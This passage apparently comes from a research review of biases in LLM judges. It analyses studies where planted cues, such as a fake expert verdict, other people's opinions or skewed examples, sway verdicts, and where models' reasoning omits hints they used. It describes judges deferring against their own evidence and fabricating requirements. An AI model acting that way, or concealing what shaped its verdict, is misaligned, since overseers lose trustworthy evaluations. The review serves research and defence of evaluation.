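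Chance may also have contributed to the gaps. Each judge gave only one verdict per answer and prompt, so there is no baseline for how much verdicts vary when the same prompt is repeated. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which ran at temperature 0.6 and produced the largest gap, because chance has probably exaggerated the largest of 72 noisy results. Gupta and colleagues report McNemar's tests for the five largest gaps they considered, but at least one p-value looks too small. DeepSeek-V3 went from 59 to 49 "unsafe" verdicts on 80 subtly flawed MT-Bench answers. A net change of ten verdicts cannot give a two-sided exact p-value below about 0.002, but the paper reports one below 0.001.

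### A search of the reasoning that found nothing

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Gupta and colleagues could measure an acknowledgment rate. Their program searched the reasoning for terms such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users", "consequence" and "my score". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments under the biased prompts. They conclude that the bias acts before the written reasoning begins, and that reading the reasoning cannot reveal it.

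A count of zero is suspiciously low. The list includes ordinary words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence", and the judge was assessing answers about things like household chemical hazards, so some of these words should have appeared by chance. If even one piece of reasoning in a thousand contained one, the chance of finding none in 4,560 would be about 1%. The result would be important if it held up, since reading the reasoning is the obvious way to check on a judge.

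Perhaps the program was searching empty text. Gupta and colleagues accessed their judges through OpenRouter, a service that provides many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens for Thinking Models* (2025), the service returned the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and models derived from it in a separate field from the answer, and only if the user asked for it. A program that looked for the reasoning inside the answer would have found none. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but it also doesn't report how many judgments came with any reasoning, which would settle the matter. An easy check would be to search the same text for a word that almost every judge must use, such as "response".

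Checking only a model's final answer for mention of a hint can be misleading, because the model may mention it only in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether reasoning models mention hints that influenced their answers. In 819 cases where a hint influenced GPT-OSS-120B's answer, the final answer never mentioned the hint, but the reasoning did in 93.0% of them.

Other experiments have found low acknowledgment rates, though rarely zero. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and looked only at answers that switched to the option the cue favoured. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion in 59% of these cases. It described the cue's influence in 6% of cases when the cue was an answer planted in its own earlier turn, and almost never when the user asked "Are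 you sure?" The reported rate also depends on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 where an earlier study had found 39%, and suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain part of the difference.

So a judge could well change its verdicts without writing about the consequences. Most of the 4,560 verdicts probably didn't change, which leaves fewer occasions for an admission than in Chua and Evans' experiment. These rates don't explain why the program found no accidental matches. Until someone confirms that the program had reasoning to read, its count of zero is weak evidence that the bias is invisible.

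### Showing a judge what other people said

When several AI agents work together, a judge may see the discussion that preceded an answer. Guerra and colleagues tested whether seeing it changes the judge's rating. In their experiment, an agent answers a question in one to three sentences, reads the views of six named, simulated people, and answers again. The six all give the correct answer, all give the same wrong answer, or split evenly. A judge then rates the truthfulness of the agent's second answer from 1 to 5, once without the discussion and once with it.

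Four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers on one of these, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

The discussion changed the agents' answers as well as the ratings. On TruthfulQA, the average probability that an answer supported the chosen wrong claim, according to a separate classifier, rose from 14.2% when the agent saw no discussion to 32.6% after six people had endorsed that claim.

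#### The ordinal model

To separate the two effects, Guerra and colleagues fit a model with one equation for the quality of an answer and another for a judge's response to it. The quality of answer $i$ is

$$\theta_i = b_{t(i)} + r_i\,\eta_{g(i),c(i)} + \sigma_\theta\epsilon_i$$

Here $b$ is the quality of the agent's first answer. The term $\eta$ is the average change in quality when agent $g$ answers again under condition $c$, such as after six wrong opinions, and $r_i$ is 1 for a second answer and 0 for a first one. The last term allows individual answers to vary around this average. Judge $j$ then responds to the answer with a score on a continuous scale:

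$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

The severity $\beta_j$ is how demanding the judge is, so a higher value means lower ratings for everything. Judges can differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two essay graders whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. The discrimination $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality.

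The last term, $\gamma_j d_i$, applies only when the judge sees the discussion. The value of $d_i$ is +1 if all six people were right, −1 if all were wrong and 0 if they were split. A positive $\gamma_j$ means that the judge rates an answer higher after a correct discussion and lower after a wrong one.

Finally, a logistic curve like the one in item response theory turns the score $\mu_{ij}$ into probabilities for the five ratings.

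#### Judges that moved in opposite directions

These are the estimates of $\gamma_j$ for the four open models. The last row is their plain average.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Average | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |

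For a TruthfulQA answer with a 50% chance of getting at least a 4 from each judge without the discussion, including six correct opinions in the prompt raises the chance to 65% for Mistral and lowers it to 42% for Gemma. Six wrong opinions lower it to 35% for Mistral and raise it to 58% for Gemma. Like Gemma, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini had negative estimates (−0.10 and −0.17), but these come from separate fits, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the others.

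A judge may mark an answer down when six people got the question right because the answer seems less complete than the statements the judge has just read. The judge may also give an answer credit for disagreeing with six wrong opinions. The model can't distinguish these explanations because it includes whether the six people were right but not whether the answer agrees with them.

The model also has no term for a change in ratings that is the same after every discussion. Suppose a judge becomes more generous whenever it sees a discussion, whatever was said. Its ratings would rise after both correct and wrong discussions, and $\gamma_j$ would be about zero. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate of −0.01 on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't establish that it ignored the discussion there. Adding a parameter per judge for the effect of seeing any discussion would fix this.

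It is also debatable whether a judge should ignore the discussion. If a judge doesn't know the correct answer, agreement among six people is some evidence, and using it could be reasonable. Calling the whole effect bias assumes the judge's task is to assess the answer from its own knowledge.

#### Checking judges against known answers

The judges disagreed a good deal even without the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.235 for the four open models. Some of the disagreement could come from some judges rating more harshly than others, since two judges can rank answers the same way and still give different ratings.

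Guerra and colleagues tested the judges' more basic ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They had the four open models rate the benchmark's correct answer and a wrong answer to each of the 1,500 questions, with and without the answer key in the prompt.

| | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
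| Difference | 1.59 | 3.30 |

The 3.30 overstates the judges' ability, because the correct answer they rated was the key itself and they only had to notice that the two texts were identical. The rubric also changed, from whether an answer is truthful to whether it is consistent with the key. The 1.59 better reflects how the judges performed in the experiment, where they rated every answer without the key.

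This also affects the model, because Guerra and colleagues used the ratings made with the key to set the two ends of its quality scale. The statistical fit passed the usual diagnostics, but those only show that the computation settled on a stable answer. The fit would pass them just as well if the judges were rating something other than truth.

### Worked examples that lean one way

Many judging prompts include a few graded examples to show how to apply the rubric. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in those examples affects the judge. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared short answers to questions about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. It judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets with different sets of four examples in the prompt. Two people also graded the answers, and another language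 model settled their disagreements.

| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: false accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: false accepts / false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
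| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human graders | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

When three of the four examples in the prompt were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. When three were rejected answers, the judge stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate on both datasets. A developer who fills the prompt with examples of good answers could therefore get a much higher benchmark score from the same answers.

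Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the judge's existing tendency to accept, which accepted examples strengthen and rejected examples must first overcome. Other judges have this tendency too. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty programs. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the incorrect pieces.

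However, the judge in this experiment showed little sign of bias toward accepting or rejecting answers when its examples were balanced. It accepted about as many answers as people did, and its false accepts and false rejects were nearly equal. Ahmad and colleagues could have tested their explanation directly by recording the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts, but they did not.

The evidence for the asymmetry also rests on a single set of examples in each direction. The set with three accepted examples had a different mix of question types from the others. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because accuracy varied by only about nine points between question types. That seems right, but the sets also contained different questions and answers. When the prompt had one example, swapping it for another moved the acceptance rate on the full NExT-QA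 test set from 53% to 71%, though the swap may have changed the answers as well as the verdicts. The choice of examples could therefore account for part of the jump. Testing several sets at each ratio, including sets with four accepted or four rejected examples, would provide much stronger evidence.

Judges can become too strict when prompted to be strict. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found that a short preamble asking for a strict grader pushed 14 of 17 open models far from human exam marks, and three of them stopped grading. *SLMJury* (2026) found that a strict persona made Phi-4-mini reject correct solutions, while a lenient one made Llama-3.1-8B, the model Ahmad and colleagues used, accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The best judges in that study barely reacted to either persona.

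The asymmetry in the video experiment can also reverse. When Brown and colleagues told judges what an earlier reviewer had concluded, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts on four of five datasets than claims of success did. Irrelevant context can therefore lower scores as well as inflate them.

### How averages hide these effects

Three of the four open models react clearly to the TruthfulQA discussions, but Mistral's reaction offsets the other two, so the average across all four is only +0.02. That average could wrongly suggest that judges ignore what other people say. Someone who uses only Gemma or only Mistral as a judge gets that model's full effect.

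The same thing can happen within one judge. In the example above, Mistral's chance of giving at least a 4 averages 50% over equal numbers of correct and wrong discussions, the same as without any discussion.

An overall rate can also hide individual errors. With three rejected examples, the video judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA was 1.5 points from the human rate, but it disagreed with the human verdict on 63 of 200 answers because its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancelled out. The number of errors alone would not have revealed the score inflation, which shows up in the direction of the errors. The judge made 73 errors with the examples that inflated its scores and 82 with one of the balanced sets.

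Averaging repeated runs of one judge doesn't remove its bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that it made scores more stable but not more accurate. Averaging different judges can sometimes remove bias if their biases oppose each other. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method that uses LLM judges to help estimate the errors of human raters, combined a judge that favours the first answer with one that favours the second. The pair's estimation error was 0.082, about half that of the worse judge alone (0.161) but slightly higher than that of the better judge alone (0.078).

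That works because the order of the answers is known, and it indicates the likely direction of each judge's bias. Nobody has comparable information about a panel that reads a discussion. Qwen2.5-7B's response was −0.01 on TruthfulQA and +0.46 on ARC-Challenge, so a panel whose biases cancel on one set of questions may be noticeably biased on another.

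## Judges that can check the evidence but are told an earlier verdict

Most of the judges discussed so far could only read. Many newer judges can also run code, query databases and open files, so they can check whether a piece of work is correct instead of estimating it from the text. These tools make judges more accurate. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 516 logs of AI agents at work and found that tools raised the average F1 score by 0.13. (F1 is 1 for a judge that passes every success and nothing else.) But in November 2026, Brown and colleagues reported that judges with tools often follow a misleading cue even though they can check the truth for themselves.

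### Design

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received the full log of an agent's attempt at a task, inspected the finished work with its tools, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The roughly 980 attempts came from five datasets. Three are parts of AJ-Bench: Postgres (changing a database), Filesystem (reorganising files) and Deep Search (answering questions from the open web). The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software). SWE-bench Verified supplied about half of the attempts.

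Each verdict was the majority of three runs. The cue always contradicted the judge's verdict under the unbiased prompt. A judge that had passed the attempt was told that a domain expert had already reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that it left some requirements unmet. A judge that had failed the attempt was told that the expert had found that it met them all.

The cue was therefore correct exactly when the judge's initial verdict was wrong. The judges' initial accuracies were between 70.5% and 76.3%, so the supposed expert was wrong about three quarters of the time, presumably more often than a real reviewer would be.

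Brown and colleagues describe the correct verdicts as coming from deterministic checks, but the verdicts for two of the datasets are less reliable than this suggests. For Deep Search, Shi and colleagues had people write a scoring rubric for each response and apply it. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, but some of them are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them. In 59.4% of these, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws, and many of the tests rejected working solutions. A judge that correctly accepts one of these solutions is counted as wrong in the experiment.

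### How many verdicts changed

These are the harmful flip rates:

| Judge | Postgres | Filesystem | Deep Search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |

According to the paper's summary, the cue overturned "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus 4.7. The highest single rate is 77%, but it is based on only 47 verdicts.

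Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the cue, at 76.3%, but its accuracy fell to 62.3% with the cue, even counting the verdicts that the cue corrected. Sonnet 4.6 went from 74.7% to 75.1%, because its 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones nearly cancelled out. Choosing between these two judges by their accuracy without the cue would therefore have meant picking the one that was far easier to sway. Part of Sonnet's advantage may come from the material, since Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent whose work the judges assessed on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench.

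The full results don't fit well with Brown and colleagues' suggestion that judges may resist the cue better where the work is easier to verify, such as on SWE-bench. Pooling the four judges, the harmful flip rate was about 22% on SWE-bench and 21% on Deep Search, where judges had to rely on web pages that sometimes failed to load. It was 48% on Postgres, where a judge can query the database directly.

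### The missing repeat baseline

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated, so some of these flips may be chance differences between two majorities. Three of the judges ran at temperature 0.7 and Opus 4.7 ran at its provider's default. In two of the paper's worked examples, the three runs without a cue split two to one. The researchers could count from their existing runs how often single unbiased runs disagree.

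Opus 4.7 had 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Sonnet 4.6 had about as many harmful flips as helpful ones, which is what noise alone would produce, so its totals don't show that the cue had any effect.

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues replaced the confident expert with someone who admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. The harmful flip rate, averaged over judges and datasets, was 11% with this remark and 31% with the expert's. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 7% and 17%. Both versions are equally exposed to noise, so the differences of 20 and 10 points are good evidence that the expert's claim changed verdicts. The 11% is much weaker evidence that a hedged remark changes verdicts, because noise alone could produce a rate of about that size.

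### Which features of the cue matter

A pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse to compare many wordings, so Brown and colleagues switched to a finer task for this part. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and it marked each kind as present or absent. The cue claimed that every kind was present. They measured the share of kinds marked absent without the cue that the judge marked present with it. If the judge marked two of seven kinds present without the cue and five with it, it added three of the remaining five, or 60%.

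| Feature varied | Share of remaining error kinds added |
|---|---|
| Assertion or request | States that the errors are present, 65%; says to treat them as found, 46%; asks the judge to check for them, 22% to 24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert, 80%; reviewer, 69%; no source, 62%; automated checker, 54%; earlier LLM judge, 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely", 62%; "likely", 41%; "appearing to", 35%; "possibly", 22% |
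| Position | System prompt, 77%; user message after the log, 66%; one remark at the end of the log, 43%; five remarks scattered through it, 34%; 25 remarks, 42% |

Telling the judge that the errors were present had a much larger effect than asking it to look for them. Some of the effect of asking may be legitimate, because the attempts had failed and a judge that looks for a particular error may find it. No one had established which errors each attempt contained, so these percentages measure how much the judge's answers changed, not how many of them were wrong.

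The large differences, such as between "definitely" and "possibly", are probably real, but the smaller ones are less certain. The claim that a domain expert had found the errors scored 65% in one set of prompts and 80% in another, where it was worded slightly differently. That 15-point gap is larger than the gap between the expert and reviewer claims. Testing several phrasings for each source would show whether the ranking holds.

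The position results suggest that the judge gave more weight to text that looked like instructions from whoever ran the evaluation. Repeating the claim in the log did not give it as much weight.

This part of the study also included a placebo of equal length. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as the placebo, so merely mentioning an expert does not explain the large shifts. The main experiment had no placebo. The wording tests covered only one judge, so the ranking of sources might differ for Opus 4.7 or the open models.

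#### Claims of failure and claims of success

To compare false claims of failure with false claims of success, Brown and colleagues went back to pass-or-fail verdicts and all four judges. On Deep Search, a false claim of failure changed 53% of the correct passes to fails, while a false claim of success changed 14% of the correct fails to passes. The figures were 61% and 34% on Postgres, 50% and 18% on Filesystem, and 28% and 5% on Terminal-Bench.

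The pattern was reversed on SWE-bench, where the rates were 21% for claims of failure and 36% for claims of success. One possible explanation in the paper is that it is hard to persuade a judge to reject a fix that passes its tests. Another is that the judges may have seen the benchmark in training, and OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions. The faulty tests may also contribute. If the tests wrongly rejected a working fix, a judge that changed its verdict from fail to pass was correcting itself, but the experiment counted this as a harmful flip.

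### How the judges went wrong

A judge could follow the cue because it stopped checking early, made something up, or deferred to the cue despite having the right evidence. To tell these apart, Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models (Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick). For each harmful flip, the panel read the judge's work under both prompts, along with the cue and the correct verdict, and voted for one explanation.

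*Over-trust* means that the judge reached the right conclusion but gave the cue's verdict instead. In one example, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the cue, the judge passed the work with 99% confidence. When told that an expert had verified failure, the judge ran similar checks and found that the evidence "strongly indicates" success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work.

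*Fabrication*, which the paper calls hallucination, means inventing evidence or a requirement. One task required three distinct text-editing macros. The judge with the cue confirmed that the agent had written them and that they produced exactly the right output. It then lowered the score because it considered two of the macros not meaningful enough, although the task did not require meaningful macros.

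*Too little checking* means that the judge stops at the first sign that the cue is right. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it created its own table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without the cue, the judge queried the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a cue that the work was complete, the judge never queried those tables and gave it 95.

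The panel attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's to over-trust. (The paper calls the Opus judge 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) The open models' flips were spread more evenly over the three explanations. These shares cover up to eight criteria, and some of these, such as the quality of the agent's reasoning, have no external check. On the question of whether the agent succeeded, the panel attributed 46% of all four judges' flips to over-trust and 33% to fabrication.

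Three people independently sorted 97 flips on that question without seeing the panel's answers. All three agreed on 76% of the flips. By majority, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to too little checking and 9% to fabrication. The panel matched their majority on 74% of the flips, but it found fabrication 26 times and the people only 9 times, so it probably understates over-trust on this question. DeepSeek-R1 alone matched the people 34% of the time, about chance for three options, and Opus 4.7 alone did slightly better than the whole panel.

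The panel and the people had to assign every flip to one of three explanations, none of which was chance, even if the judge would have changed its verdict without the cue. Giving the panel pairs of unbiased runs that happened to disagree would show how often it attributes a flip to over-trust when the judge saw no cue.

If over-trust is the main problem, telling a judge to investigate more may not help, since it already has the evidence. Brown and colleagues also found that the two Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more turns (correlations of about 0.2), while the open models flipped less often in longer runs. But the study didn't control the number of turns. Difficult attempts probably take longer to check and leave more room for doubt, so the correlation doesn't show that longer checking makes a judge more likely to flip.

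### Four attempted fixes

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6. The first was a single line warning the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling it to reach its own conclusion. The second made the judge list the requirements and cite evidence for each. The third was a page of advice based on the judge's past failures. The fourth was a second pass that overturned a fail if the judge had not cited a specific fault.

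| Fix | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice from past failures | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass on fails | 16% | 29% |

The starting rates don't match the main experiment, where pooling all of Sonnet 4.6's verdicts gives 11% and 33%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Brown and colleagues conclude that no fix removes the bias, but the 5% that remains under the warning could be noise, since there is again no repeat baseline to compare it with.

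The fixes also had an advantage they would lack in practice, because the researchers wrote the warning knowing that the cue would be an earlier verdict. The page of advice tells the judge that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence, which nearly describes the cue. A warning written without this knowledge might work less well against another kind of misleading context.

#### What the warning costs

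The warning removed more than half of the helpful flips, though not all of these were worth keeping. The panel sorted the helpful flips of all four judges and attributed 29% to the judge deferring to a cue that happened to be right, 38% to a new reading of the same evidence, and 33% to the cue leading the judge to run a decisive check it had skipped. For example, one agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the page with the list would not load. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no cue, but with the cue it found an archived copy of the page, which did not list the film.

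A judge with a flip rate of zero would have missed this. Whether that is a price worth paying depends on how often the earlier verdict is right. Suppose a judge is right about 75 of 100 attempts and flips at the rates in the table, the earlier reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and an earlier verdict that agrees with the judge changes nothing. The judge's accuracy then changes as follows:

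| Earlier reviewer is right | Change without the warning | Change with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −3.0 points | −0.4 points |
| 70% of the time | +1.2 points | +1.0 points |
| 90% of the time | +5.4 points | +2.3 points |

The warning improves accuracy if the reviewer is right less than about 68% of the time and lowers it if the reviewer is right more often. The rates are too uncertain for the exact threshold to mean much, but zero flips is a sensible goal only when the context is irrelevant or its source is poor. The cue in this experiment described a competent reviewer, whose earlier verdict is evidence.

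Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, have found a similar trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models not to defer to the user. The less often models then adopted users' suggestions, the less often they also adopted suggestions from reliable sources (the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for frontier models). Half of those suggestions were correct. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist unsupported pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave way 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown good evidence.

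The trade-off may not be inevitable. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model on both skills, it gave way 26 points less often on that dataset and corrected itself slightly more often, but in many of their other tests joint training did not improve both skills. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that caving in and self-correction are no longer linked once a model has enough room to reason. Brown and colleagues' judges had plenty of room, but the warning still suppressed both kinds of flip.

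A warning may also fail to reduce the influence of an earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested judges without tools and told them to disregard earlier assessments. When GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages by whether they followed the rules, it changed 10.2% of its correct verdicts to match a wrong earlier label without the warning and 4.3% with it. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, a low earlier score reduced its score by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. The warning also raised the score from 4.25 to 4.50 when the prompt contained no earlier score. Because a warning can change verdicts by itself, an experimenter who tests one has to add it to both prompts of the pair.

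Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt where possible. If the earlier verdict might be useful, a developer could have the judge decide without it first, then investigate only the cases where the judge disagrees with it. It would help if that investigation required evidence that someone else can rerun. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that does this for completed agent runs, keeping the checks behind each verdict so that a person can replay them. If a judge confirmed all 200 database records but then deferred to an expert's contrary verdict, the saved checks would contradict the judge's own verdict.

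## Comparing the written rationales

In everyday use, people have one verdict and one rationale from an LLM judge, and they usually check the verdict just by reading the rationale. This works only if the rationale includes what influenced the verdict. Paired prompts can test whether it does, because the experimenter knows exactly which context was added and can look for it in the rationale.

The simplest measure is the acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that mention the cue. It is much more informative when the experimenter also records whether each verdict changed.

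| Verdict | Cue in rationale | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Mentioned | The cue changed the verdict openly, or the judge dismissed the cue and the verdict changed anyway |
| Changed | Not mentioned | The cue changed the verdict without appearing in the reasons, or the verdict changed by chance |
| Unchanged | Mentioned | The judge noticed the cue and set it aside, or cited it for a verdict it would have given anyway |
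| Unchanged | Not mentioned | The cue had no effect, or too small an effect to change the verdict |

A mention at least alerts the reader. The tool-using judges that deferred to a supposed expert sometimes wrote that their own evidence contradicted the expert, so a reader could have caught the error. But a model can also mention a factor and dismiss it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, models decided on loans, job interviews and university places. Grok 4.1 Fast described loan applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which doesn't establish that the demographics had no effect.

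Even the most suspicious-looking result, a changed verdict whose rationale doesn't mention the cue, doesn't prove that the cue affected the verdict. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for the minority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The reported p-value implies about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were due to chance, about as many in the other direction probably were too, which leaves only about 90 flips attributable to religion. In the other 260, the model may have had nothing to disclose. The study had no baseline from repeating identical prompts, so we can't tell how accurate this estimate is.

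### Two rationales for one answer

In an invented pair, the question is why we have leap years, and the answer is "A year is about 365 and a quarter days long, so we add a day every four years to make up the difference."

| | Unbiased prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | None | This answer was written in 1950. |
| Score | 8 | 6 |
| Rationale | Correct and easy to follow. It leaves out the exception for most century years. | The main point is right, but the answer never explains what would go wrong without the extra day. |

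Both faults are real, and neither rationale mentions the date. Only the comparison shows that the judge criticized different things, and even this difference could be due to chance, since a judge may pick a different fault each time it evaluates the same answer.

The experimenter can set a repeat baseline for the reasons instead of the verdicts by running each prompt ten times and counting how often each fault comes up. If the missing explanation appears in two rationales without the date and nine with it, the date has probably changed what the judge looks for.

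In a real example from the loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, without citing religion in either.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tries to automate the comparison. It converts each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and measures how far the embedding moves when labels are added but the verdict stays the same. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), the average distances for its five small judges ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, which the paper describes as substantial rewriting. I would expect far smaller distances between two short comments on the same summaries, because under the paper's formula 0.75 means that the embeddings point in largely opposite directions.

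The figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. Either way, an embedding can't distinguish a new reason from a new wording of the old one.

### Hints that models use without disclosing

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found a mismatch between models' answers and their stated reasons. In one test, the prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Both moved models towards wrong answers, and the step-by-step reasoning supported those answers with no mention of the pattern or the suggestion.

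Several of the same researchers extended this to nine biases. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, read 1,040 responses in which versions of GPT-3.5 gave the answer the prompt favoured. For most biases, no response mentioned the influence. When the user had suggested the answer, the original model mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time. On a broad set of exam questions, 27.2% of all GPT-3.5's responses were biased but internally consistent, so a reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to object to the reasoning.

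Reasoning models disclose more, but the rate varies by model and by type of hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) put six kinds of hint into exam questions. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers. *Lie to Me* repeated the experiment with more explicit hints on 12 open models, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models disclosed a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. Most of the labels in judging experiments resemble the professor's opinion more than the leaked key.

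In the same study, as in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the hint appeared much less often in the final answers than in the reasoning. A keyword count found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers.

In all these experiments, the researchers inferred the influence from a changed answer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) instead trained models to have a particular bias on clinical questions, which leaves much less doubt that the bias affected their answers. When these models chose the biased answer, their reasoning cited the relevant feature 79% of the time for the race bias, 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias. A strong bias can therefore have a low acknowledgment rate, and the rate for one bias is a poor guide to the rate for another.

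### Two studies of silent judges

The experiments above had models answer questions. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the idea to judging. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two factual answers or two stories, each labeled with a date or source. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The detailed results cover 34 conditions of 100 pairs each, and the reported acknowledgment rate is zero in all of them.

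*The Judge Who Never Admits*, the 2026 successor by Marioriyad and colleagues, uses six judges and six kinds of label: source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each condition again has 100 pairs. These results show how widely the two measures can diverge:

| Label | Judge | Material | Shift (points) | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
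| 2025 or 1950 | Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Llama3-70B | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Human or LLM | Gemma-3-27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Black or White | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |
| Black or White | Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

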